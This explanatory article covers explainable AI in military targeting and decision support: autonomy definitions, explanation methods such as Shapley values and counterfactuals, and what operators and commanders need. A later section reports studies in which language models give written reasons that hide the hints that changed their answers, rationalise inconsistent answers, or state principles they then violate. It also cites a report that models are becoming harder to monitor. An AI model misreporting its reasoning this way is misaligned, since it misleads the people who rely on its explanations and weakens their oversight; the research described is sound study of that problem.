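# Explainable AI in military decision-making: explaining machine decisions to the people who use them

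## How AI takes part in military decisions, and why explanations are wanted

Explainable AI is the design of AI systems that explain to a particular person why they produced one output and not another. Armed forces are interested in it because software now proposes targets, ranks threats and, in some weapons, determines when to fire. Thomas Kenney, then chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, told an industry conference in Tampa, Florida, in May 2022 that an "algorithm needs to tell us why it made the decision it did," according to the military technology news site C4ISRNET.

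Kenney wanted explanations mainly because he expected future wars to move so fast that AI systems would talk to other AI systems and reach decisions with perhaps no human in control. The military already expects a Navy SEAL team to explain its decisions after an overseas deployment, and Kenney thought it should expect the same of software. At present, he said, officials ask engineers why they wrote an algorithm the way they did. He wanted the algorithm itself to explain its decisions to the person using it. He said the systems would also have to explain their decisions to each other, or the United States would never win a strategic fight that AI dominates. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already shown early explainable systems in 2018.

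Kenney spoke of a "semantic layer" that would put data into layperson's terms for the specialists on the battlefield, who were not data scientists. According to GovCIO Media's *SOCOM CDO* (2022), he also asked at the same conference what the Defense Department was using its data for if it did not know where the data came from. In *Investing in a Digital Future*, the slides for his talk, he listed automatically labelling and classifying data as a mission-critical need. Machine judgment therefore begins well before anyone picks a target. For example, when a program labels a shape in an image as a vehicle, every later step builds on that label.

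### From sensor to strike

US forces call the path from first sighting to strike the "kill chain". Its six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (Benitez, 2017, *It's About Time*). Finding means detecting a possible target in an image or signal, fixing means identifying it and determining its exact position, and tracking means following it as it moves. At the target step, staff decide whether they may and should attack, check who else is nearby, choose a weapon and get a commander's approval. Engaging means carrying out the strike, and assessing means determining what it did.

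Benitez gives the example of a strike in Baghdad on April 7, 2003. At about 2 p.m. someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a neighbourhood of the city. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a crater. Most of that hour went to handling information and deciding, which software can shorten.

AI can take part in almost every step of a military decision, and detection is the most familiar. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in the summer of 2020, in which a program scanned satellite images to suggest targets. It picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers in the command post to confirm the target. After they did, the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

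The next step is fusion, in which software combines reports from many sources into one picture. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic detectors, electronic warfare feeds, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces Delta back to a digital map that volunteers made in 2016 for soldiers in Donbas. A commander looking at a fused picture sees one symbol on a map and may not know which of these sources it came from.

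Ranking options and recommending actions are a small step beyond fusing data into a single picture. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed mostly American products and proposals and found tasks that included choosing artillery targets, pairing them with weapons, generating courses of action and forecasting the outcome of combat. Many products cover several of these tasks, including the Maven Smart System, the software that the US military uses for intelligence and targeting. Probasco and colleagues are concerned about this breadth. Testers can check a tool that marks which ground a sniper could see from a given point, but an all-purpose assistant that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence and sends commands to a drone is far harder to check. Its conversational style also encourages operators to use it for tasks that nobody has tested.

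People usually check the output between these steps. In the Kentucky National Guard's artillery brigade, according to a Guard account, AI sifts incoming data by parameters that the user sets. Analysts and operations staff then validate the result against the commander's objective before it goes to the fire-control software that generates a fire mission. How much protection such checks give depends on what the machine produces. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports on a 2023 panel in The Hague where Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made this point. He said that when a system only detects objects in satellite images, its output still passes through human decision-makers who can catch errors, but that there is much less of a human buffer when the system selects actions.

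### Systems that advise and systems that fire

A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations, but a person makes the formal decision. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law on the same panel, distinguished the two by their link to physical force. The software in an autonomous weapon can use force based on its result, whereas a decision-support system needs a human to act on its result.

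US policy recognises a category between the two. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, tests this distinction with the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation sighted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, it is hard to say whether the operator or the software selected those targets.

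It is similarly unclear whether decision-support software counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS argues that a program that combines data feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike already selects targets, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover it even if it runs on a server far from any munition. The definition matters for explanation because the directive requires weapon technologies to be "explainable by relevant personnel" but exempts systems that are not weapon systems. A program that only recommends targets would seem to be exempt, although its recommendation may determine who is attacked as much as a missile's seeker does. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days; no revised text appears to be public.

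Systems can also be sorted by the role a person plays. A person in the loop must approve each action, as in the 2020 exercise, where the message to the rocket launcher waited for the soldiers to confirm the tank. A person on the loop doesn't approve each action but can intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force while a human overseer can override them. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, works this way in its automatic mode. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a person normally controls the gun directly, but an operator facing more incoming missiles than a human can track may switch it to engage them by itself.

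A person who is off the loop has no part in the action while it happens. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that flies beyond communications range, searches for a target with a computer-vision algorithm and attacks what it identifies. Nobody can overrule it after launch. The closest system in use may be Russia's V2U drone. CSIS describes it as fully autonomous but also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy.

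Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, would drop the language of loops because it suggests constant supervision, which even ordinary guided weapons do not have. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and never mentions a human in the loop. With the imagined missile, a commander and an operator exercise that judgment before launch. If Horowitz is right, an explanation that appears in mid-flight would not help anyone. People would need to understand before launch how the missile picks its targets, or find out afterwards why it picked this one.

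Official statements differ on the role of humans in military decisions. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI reduces processes that took hours or days to seconds. The next month the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official described the present.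 Planning is still fairly clearly moving toward more autonomy. In September 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered preparations for a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### Why a learned model is opaque

Some programs are fairly easy to explain because people wrote the rules they follow. Suppose staff write a rule that puts a vehicle at the top of the list if it has tracks and a gun turret, is inside a marked zone, and is heading for friendly troops. An operator can look up which conditions a top-ranked vehicle met and dispute any of them. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, these programs are readable because their builders encode human knowledge of a problem in symbols that humans understand.

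The builders of a learned model instead collect a large number of labelled images and use a training procedure to find the pattern. The model receives each image as a list of numbers x that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by a table of weights W, adds constants b and applies a simple fixed function g, which gives h = g(Wx + b). Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it, using its own weights, and the last layer produces a score, such as 0.9 for "tank". Training starts with arbitrary weights. It then measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times.

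Training produces perhaps millions of weights, and usually no single weight stands for a turret or a track. An engineer can print them all and repeat the calculation exactly, and still be unable to translate it into reasons that tell a gunner why one image scored 0.9 and the next 0.4.

The networks that recognise objects in images and the large language models in newer decision-support products are opaque in the sense described. Not every learned system is, since training can also produce a short decision tree that anyone can follow. A rule book written by people can be opaque too, because if it has tens of thousands of interacting rules, even the people who wrote it may not understand it.

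Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle from the difficulty of understanding how a model works, though people often call both a "black box". According to another Small Wars Journal article, on AI for Special Operations Command, almost all AI companies treat the workings of their products as proprietary, so the user has to trust the model. A better contract could give the user access to those workings, but it wouldn't make them easier to understand. Some companies already publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and people can learn very little about how a model works from those numbers alone.

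A model's opacity matters most when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston and then has to work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators can't always tell when performance has dropped. The hope is that an explanation would show them what the model relies on, so that they might notice if it is something peculiar to Houston.

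### Who wants an explanation

The engineer wants to know which part of the model or its training data caused an error, to fix it. The operator must decide, sometimes in seconds, whether to follow the system's current recommendation. The commander is responsible for the use of force and needs to know when to rely on the system at all. The legal adviser must advise on whether an attack would be lawful, and needs to know what the system's output does and does not establish. The investigator must later reconstruct what the system produced, what people knew and who approved the result.

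Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the panel in The Hague that a system that detects the shape of a tank has not judged whether it is lawful to attack that tank at that moment. A good explanation of the detection might be all the engineer needed, but it would leave the legal adviser with most of the work still to do.

Kenney's demand raises the question of whom the explanation is for. The Pentagon's directive does not settle this, because "relevant personnel" could mean any of the five groups. Under its wording, the personnel also do the explaining, whereas Kenney wanted the explanation to come from the algorithm. Kenney called explainable AI "a little bit different" from ethical AI. The two differ because a system might come with an accurate explanation of a wrongful decision.

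The remaining problem, which follows from Kenney's own forecast, is that people may have too little time to read explanations. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies human-machine teams at the Dutch research organisation TNO, told the panel that users may blindly follow a system's decision if they cannot explain how it was reached, but that they have no time to consider the information if they are given too much. He recommended keeping explanations brief. If machines exchange decisions faster than a person can read even a brief explanation, it is unclear what people should rely on instead.

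## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and whether it is true

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system produced one output rather than another. The contrast matters because people who question a decision usually have an alternative in mind. An operator who asks why a program flagged a truck as a missile launcher wants to know why it didn't classify the truck as ordinary cargo transport. "Because it has a long chassis and eight wheels" may be true of the image, but it doesn't help the operator if half the cargo trucks on that road have them too.

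In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 publications and note that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably. They also distinguish local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the whole model. The operator with the flagged truck needs a local explanation, whereas a commander would benefit more from a global one.

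### What an explanation is not

Suppose a program watches a road through a drone's camera and a radio receiver, and has just flagged a truck. The unit using the program could have any one of four useful things and still have no explanation of why it flagged the truck.

A unit might have the program's complete code and weights. If the program arrived yesterday, shows only flags and saves no records, transparency of the code is all the unit has. Staff still can't say why the program flagged a particular truck, because the weights of a large network don't translate into reasons.

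Or the code might be secret, but the operator has watched the program for six months. The operator has noticed that it flags long trucks with canvas covers when the sun is low, and so expected this flag. The program is predictable to the operator, who still doesn't know whether it reacts to the canvas, the shadows or something that tends to appear with them.

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that predictability is enough for many weapons already in service. Guns like the Phalanx select targets mainly by speed and heading. A sailor who can tell when such a gun will and won't work can use it responsibly without knowing why it fires at one object rather than another. This argument is convincing for a simple gun but less so for the truck program, because an operator who has only noticed a pattern can't tell whether it will still hold when the season changes.

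A third possibility is a confidence score, such as 0.90 next to the flag. If the score is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 vehicles that receive it are launchers. This is useful even when the code is secret, the program is new to the unit and nobody keeps records. But the score doesn't show what the program reacted to, which could be launch tubes or mud on the lens.

Finally, the software might log the image, the time, the software version and the flag, so that an investigator can reconstruct the sequence later. A program can keep a perfect log even if its workings are secret and its behaviour is erratic. The log provides traceability, but it records what went in and what came out, not the reason for the flag.

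The reverse is also possible. Suppose the operator reads on the screen that the program flagged the truck because of a radio signal from its position, and would not have flagged it otherwise. If that is accurate, the operator has an explanation, even if the code is secret, the screen shows no score, the software saves nothing, and nobody can guess what it will flag next.

An accurate explanation describes how a program reached its decision, but the decision may still be wrong. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. For example, an explanation may be right that the program reacted to a truck's radio signal, but the truck may still be an ambulance.

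### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to get an explanation is to use a model that a person can read, such as a list of three rules or a table of points to add up, so that nobody has to construct an explanation afterwards. Rudin's main example comes from American courts, where judges consult COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. CORELS, a program that searches data for if-then patterns, found three rules that predict rearrest about as well using only age and the number of past crimes.

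*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a reason why readable models may exist more often than people expect. A problem can have a great many models that are about equally accurate, and a developer can look among them for one that people can follow. Rudin found something similar when predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to read its models, which let it find and correct faults in the data.

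Someone who reads a short rule list can also see what is missing from it. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know that. If the truck program were a rule list with a line about radio signals but none about who is transmitting, its operator could notice the gap.

Readable models work best when their inputs are meaningful quantities, such as an aircraft's speed, altitude and radar emissions. Camera images are harder for them because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin acknowledges that deep networks have a large advantage in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some readability into them without losing accuracy. Because so much military AI starts from images, armed forces will probably keep using many models that need a separate explanation.

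### Dividing a score among the cues

When a model is too complex to read, feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Two widely used tools are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the set of inputs, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's scores for similar sets. SHAP divides the score among the inputs, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

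To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the truck program responds to only two cues: whether the truck is moving in a convoy and whether a certain type of radio signal is coming from its position.

| Cues present | Score for "missile launcher" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Convoy movement only | 0.30 |
| Radio signal only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The truck on the road has both cues and scores 0.90. To find how much of this belongs to each cue, start with neither and add them one at a time, in both possible orders. If convoy movement comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. The radio signal then raises it from 0.30 to 0.90, a gain of 0.60. In the other order, the signal comes first and adds 0.30, and convoy movement then adds 0.50. Each cue's Shapley value is its average gain:

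Convoy movement: (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35

Radio signal: (0.60 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.45

The two values add up to 0.80, which is exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. For any number of cues n, the value of cue i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other cues, and v(S) is the score when only the cues in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those cues come before i; with two cues it is always one half. Twenty cues have more than a million combinations, so software often estimates the result from a sample of them. Someone must also decide what counts as the absence of a cue. That is easy for a radio signal, but software has to replace a missing patch of an image with something, and filling the patch with grey may give different values from blurring it.

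The table shows an interaction between the two factors that cannot be seen from the two numbers alone. Convoy movement adds 0.20 on its own, and the signal adds 0.30. A further 0.30 is added only when both are present, and Shapley's rule splits it equally between them. Suppose the operator now learns that the radio signal was a false reading. The program's score without the signal is 0.30, but an operator who subtracted the signal's 0.45 from 0.90 would expect 0.45.

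People seem to add attributions up. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they used explanations to guess a model's predictions. All those who saw attributions with a direction, for or against each label, added them up, usually starting with the longest bars. Adding is a sound way to recover the output that the attributions describe, but it is unreliable for working out what the model would do if one of the inputs were different. The students who saw only how important each input was, without a direction, used three different strategies, one of which ignored the values of the inputs.

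### Asking what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation answers the operator's what-if question directly. It describes the smallest change to the input that would have given a different output. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write this as

x′ = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where x is the real input, f is the model and d measures how far apart two inputs are. The counterfactual x′ is the nearest input on which the model's output differs.

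Suppose the truck program recommends firing when the score is at least 0.70. With both cues the score is 0.90, so it recommends firing. Without the radio signal the score is 0.30, so it does not. The explanation is then one sentence: "The program would not have recommended firing if there had been no radio signal."

That sentence is true, but a similar sentence about the convoy would be too, because without convoy movement the score is 0.40, which is also below 0.70. Each change removes one cue, so the definition does not determine which to report unless someone specifies that one change is bigger. An operator who reads only about the signal may conclude that the convoy did not matter. The Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.35 can mislead in a similar way, because they suggest that the signal mattered somewhat more, although the recommendation needed both cues.

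The recommendation also depends on the threshold. If staff had set it at 0.35, the radio signal alone would have been enough for the program to recommend firing, but convoy movement alone would not. A full explanation of the recommendation therefore has to include the threshold and the fact that staff chose it.

Neither method establishes whose radio it is, how old the reading is, or whether the convoy is carrying missiles or flour. The signal might come from enemy soldiers, from aid workers who bought the same model, or from another vehicle passing behind the truck. The attributions and counterfactuals are exact because all four scores in the table are known, but they would be the same for an aid convoy that produced the same two cues. To learn about the truck itself, the operator needs evidence from outside the program.

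### Heatmaps and similar cases

For an image, software usually displays attributions as colours laid over the picture. One way to make such a heatmap is to cover a small square of the image, run the model again and record how far the score falls. The software repeats this across the whole picture, and areas where the score fell sharply appear in bright colours. Another way is to calculate from the network's weights how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.

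A heatmap can expose a crude error quickly. If the bright area lies on the snow beside the truck, the operator has good reason to doubt the flag. A bright area on the truck is harder to interpret, because the map shows which part of the image affected the score but not why.

Software can also show similar past cases. A network turns each image into a list of numbers before it produces a score, and the software can search the training images for those whose lists are closest to the new image's. The operator might see four launchers and a fire engine, each with its label. This can reveal that someone mislabelled an example, or that every launcher in the training set stood in the same desert. It also suits the way people think. Several students in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study recalled earlier examples with similar values and based their guesses on them.

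The operator still has to work out what the similar images have in common, which might be the camera angle rather than the vehicle. It also matters whether the model used those images to reach its result. In the case-based models Rudin mentions, the comparison is part of the calculation. If a separate tool looks up similar images after the network has produced its score, they illustrate the result but may have had little influence on it.

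### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and any chat model will write an explanation afterwards if asked. An operator could ask a planning assistant why it ranked the truck above a fuel depot and read a clear paragraph a few seconds later, without needing to know what an attribution is.

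The model produces this explanation the same way it produces any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. Nothing in that procedure guarantees that the stated reasons match the calculation behind the ranking. Reasoning written before the answer is somewhat more likely to match, since the model's later words depend on its earlier ones, but the answer may already be largely determined before the reasoning begins.

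### Whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what caused the output. It is different from being convincing, and Rudin illustrates the difference with two heatmaps of a photograph of a dog. The heatmaps look essentially the same, although one is supposed to show the evidence that the image contains a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it contains a transverse flute.

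An operator who saw only the heatmap for "husky" would probably find it persuasive. Rudin criticises researchers for showing heatmaps only for the correct label, because these maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label is, and could look the same for a model that is always wrong. The maps may correctly show which parts of the picture affected the score, but they do not explain why the network answered "husky" and not "flute", which the definition of an explanation requires. Heatmaps for "missile launcher" and "mobile crane" might highlight a truck's long chassis in the same way, so a cautious operator could ask to see both.

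Rudin argues more generally against explaining opaque models after the fact. Many explanation tools build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know in which cases.

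Even an imitation whose outputs always match may give the wrong reasons. Models that predict rearrest rely mostly on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data that Rudin examined. An imitation that used race could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well, and a defendant who relied on it would conclude that race was the reason, although the original model never used it. An imitation of the truck program might likewise attribute the program's flags to the northern road because most trucks with that radio drive there. Rudin would call such results summaries of a model's predictions rather than explanations.

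This is a strong reason to distrust imitations, but it doesn't rule out every explanation of an opaque model, because an explanation can be incomplete and still be true. The counterfactual about the radio signal omits most of what the truck program does, but anyone can confirm it by removing the signal from the input and running the program again. Rudin's general argument shows that a simple explanation of a complex model must be incomplete, but each explanation has to be tested to find out whether it is also false.

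### Testing what language models write about their answers

Researchers have done much of this testing on language models. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may produce reasons that justify an answer it was going to give anyway, or coherent-sounding steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. To detect such reasoning, researchers mostly change the input. In the usual design, outlined in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), they prepare two versions of an input, one with an addition such as a biasing hint, and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the hint.

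*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran such a test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint toward a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third to an answer key that someone had accessed without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, and another AI model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

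It did so in 69.7% of those runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures are not very firm, since a second way of judging the same texts gave 82.6% overall. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier test by other researchers had found 39%. The difference is probably due in part to Young's hints being more explicit.

The differences between hints may be more useful to a military reader. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. In a headquarters, senior officers' opinions and earlier assessments are both common. If planning assistants behave like these models, their reasoning will often fail to mention that a senior officer's opinion, or the assistant's own earlier assessment, changed the result.

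Young also compared the working text with the final answer a user reads. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of working texts but in only about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A keyword search can't establish that, and a short answer has little room for reasons. Either way, an operator who sees only the answer would usually not find out about the hint.

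Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete. They repeated the hint test on three fairly small models and found, as others had, that it classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. In one of their other tests on the same cases, they replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It did in more than 20% of the cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so in those cases the reasoning had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

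They also had the models answer each question many times. If the models omitted the hint only because their explanations were incomplete, some attempts should mention it. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in formatting or in data tags, more attempts made little difference. The objection is right about what a missing hint proves, but their results suggest that incompleteness explains only some of the omissions. The objection also offers little reassurance to an operator, who reads only one explanation.

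Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions that differed only in the order of the things compared, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, so that one answer must be yes and the other no. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked whether India's Ajay River lies south of an Argentine salt flat, reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. It answered no to this second question in 126 of 200 attempts.

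Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model did far worse on one question than the other and its errors matched a general bias toward yes or no on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers acknowledge that a change in wording might lead a model to recall different facts, but they found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began. These are older models, and the better ones rarely failed. But each argument looked reasonable on its own, so an operator who had asked only one of the two questions would have had no reason to suspect anything.

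Other results favour written explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second patient who differed in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

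gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

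Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, which again killed the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight. In targeting, a commander may approve a system because its stated principles sound right, so this kind of error is more worrying than a vague explanation.

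Kalyvas and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, in which a model states its own counterfactual. Ten models classified short texts, for example film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers then asked each model to make the smallest edit that would change its own classification, and fed the edited text back in to see whether it did. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When the researchers told the models to identify the key reasons before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to what human readers had marked as important. However, these edits changed the classification less often, so they were less accurate as explanations of the models' behaviour.

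Experiments have given conflicting results on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong effect of size, while Young found almost none. Data from Mayne and colleagues may explain the difference. Very small models explained themselves poorly, but the link with size broke down once models passed a modest level of ability. Most of the models that Kalyvas and colleagues used were small by current standards. Waiting for bigger models is therefore not an obvious remedy, and according to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, methods for improving faithfulness directly remain limited. All of these tests used civilian material such as exam questions and patient records, so the percentages cannot be read as error rates for a targeting assistant.

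*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When a model shows no reasoning, an operator can only ask for reasons afterwards. Tests like those of Mayne and of Kalyvas would still apply, because they compare an explanation with what the model does next and don't need its written reasoning. But they take many repeated runs, so someone would have to do them before the system reaches the operator.

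## Explaining to operators rather than only to engineers

An explanation can be faithful and still be no use to the person who reads it. For example, a drone's recognition program might miss missile launchers under camouflage netting because hardly any of its training images showed netting. That explanation helps an engineer, who can add the missing images and retrain the program. The operator watching the drone's video can't retrain it, and instead needs a warning that "no launchers found" is weak evidence that there are none in the wood below. The commander needs to know about the weakness early enough to send a patrol or a different sensor on the mission.

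Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that whether a system is interpretable depends on who has to interpret it. One of their examples is an operation to kill or capture someone. Analysts query a recognition system and pass the results to a mission commander, who gives the order. A tribunal may examine the order later. The analysts need to know whether they have asked the right question, and may have to query the system again when the commander wants to know more. The commander needs reasons for the output but would probably gain little from seeing the system's inner workings. Because the commander relies on the analysts' summary, a good explanation from the system won't help the commander if the analysts leave out the important part.

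Knowing what the system reacts to would help the people it is looking for avoid it. An explanation detailed enough for an operator to spot the system's errors could therefore also help an enemy cause them. This gives armed forces a reason for secrecy that is unrelated to protecting a company's product.

### The questions a user would ask

DARPA's research programme on explainable AI started from the user's questions. David Gunning, who managed it, listed six in a November 2017 briefing (Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). The user wants to know why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

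An operator or analyst is the most likely person to ask why the system produced a particular output. A commander has to judge when the system as a whole succeeds or fails before assigning it a task. The question of when to trust the system is harder to classify, because an operator has to apply general knowledge of where the system fails to a single output. Correcting an error is mostly the engineer's job, although an operator can sometimes fix a wrong input.

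Few explanations answer all six questions. In Gunning's illustration, today's software labels a picture as a cat with a probability of 0.93, while an explainable system adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws and shows one of the features it used. The user then knows why the system chose "cat", but still doesn't know what sort of picture it would mislabel.

The briefing describes two kinds of user. An analyst searching a huge collection of video and other data receives reasons for each item the software recommends and decides which to pursue. An operator directing autonomous vehicles receives an explanation in a review after the mission and uses it to decide which tasks to delegate next time. DARPA's plan for vehicle operators was thus more modest than Kenney's later request. Three teams worked only on autonomous systems. Two of them, at Oregon State University and the research company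 PARC, designed tools for test pilots, whose work falls between an engineer's and an operator's.

Gunning also set out how to judge an explanation. Evaluators would ask users whether it was clear and useful, but also check whether users made better decisions, trusted the system appropriately and could predict what it would do. An explanation that users like could fail all the other checks. The ability to correct errors counted only as "extra credit", which seems low given that correcting errors is on the list of users' questions.

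### Three levels of transparency

The US Army Research Laboratory has a model of what an operator's screen should show while a mission is under way. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted it from a psychological theory of how people keep track of a changing situation. In that theory, people notice the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together and project what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned this into three levels of information about a machine:

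| Level | What the screen shows | Example for an unmanned vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goals and proposed actions | The route it intends to take |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account | The nearer vehicle lacks the right sensor |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, with the uncertainty | Arrival time, chance of success, age of the weather report |

Much of the report is about fitting explanations onto a screen without giving the operator too much text to read. In one design, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and faint if the vehicle is poorly equipped for the job. An operator who wonders why the planner didn't choose the closest vehicle can see from its faint icon that it is poorly equipped. Another design shows fuel as a row of blocks with a red line at the refuelling limit, so a plan that uses too much fuel visibly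 crosses the line.

The operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and projected outcome may be enough for an informed decision. This leaves out the reasoning, so even a model designed to make machines transparent to operators doesn't always require an explanation of why the machine proposed the action.

They also say that transparency should not always increase trust. If a system is unreliable, a good screen should make the operator trust it less. The aim is for operators to accept the system's suggestions when they are right and override them when they are wrong. But an operator may correctly reject a bad plan and replace it with another bad one, because an explanation that exposes a mistake doesn't necessarily show what to do instead.

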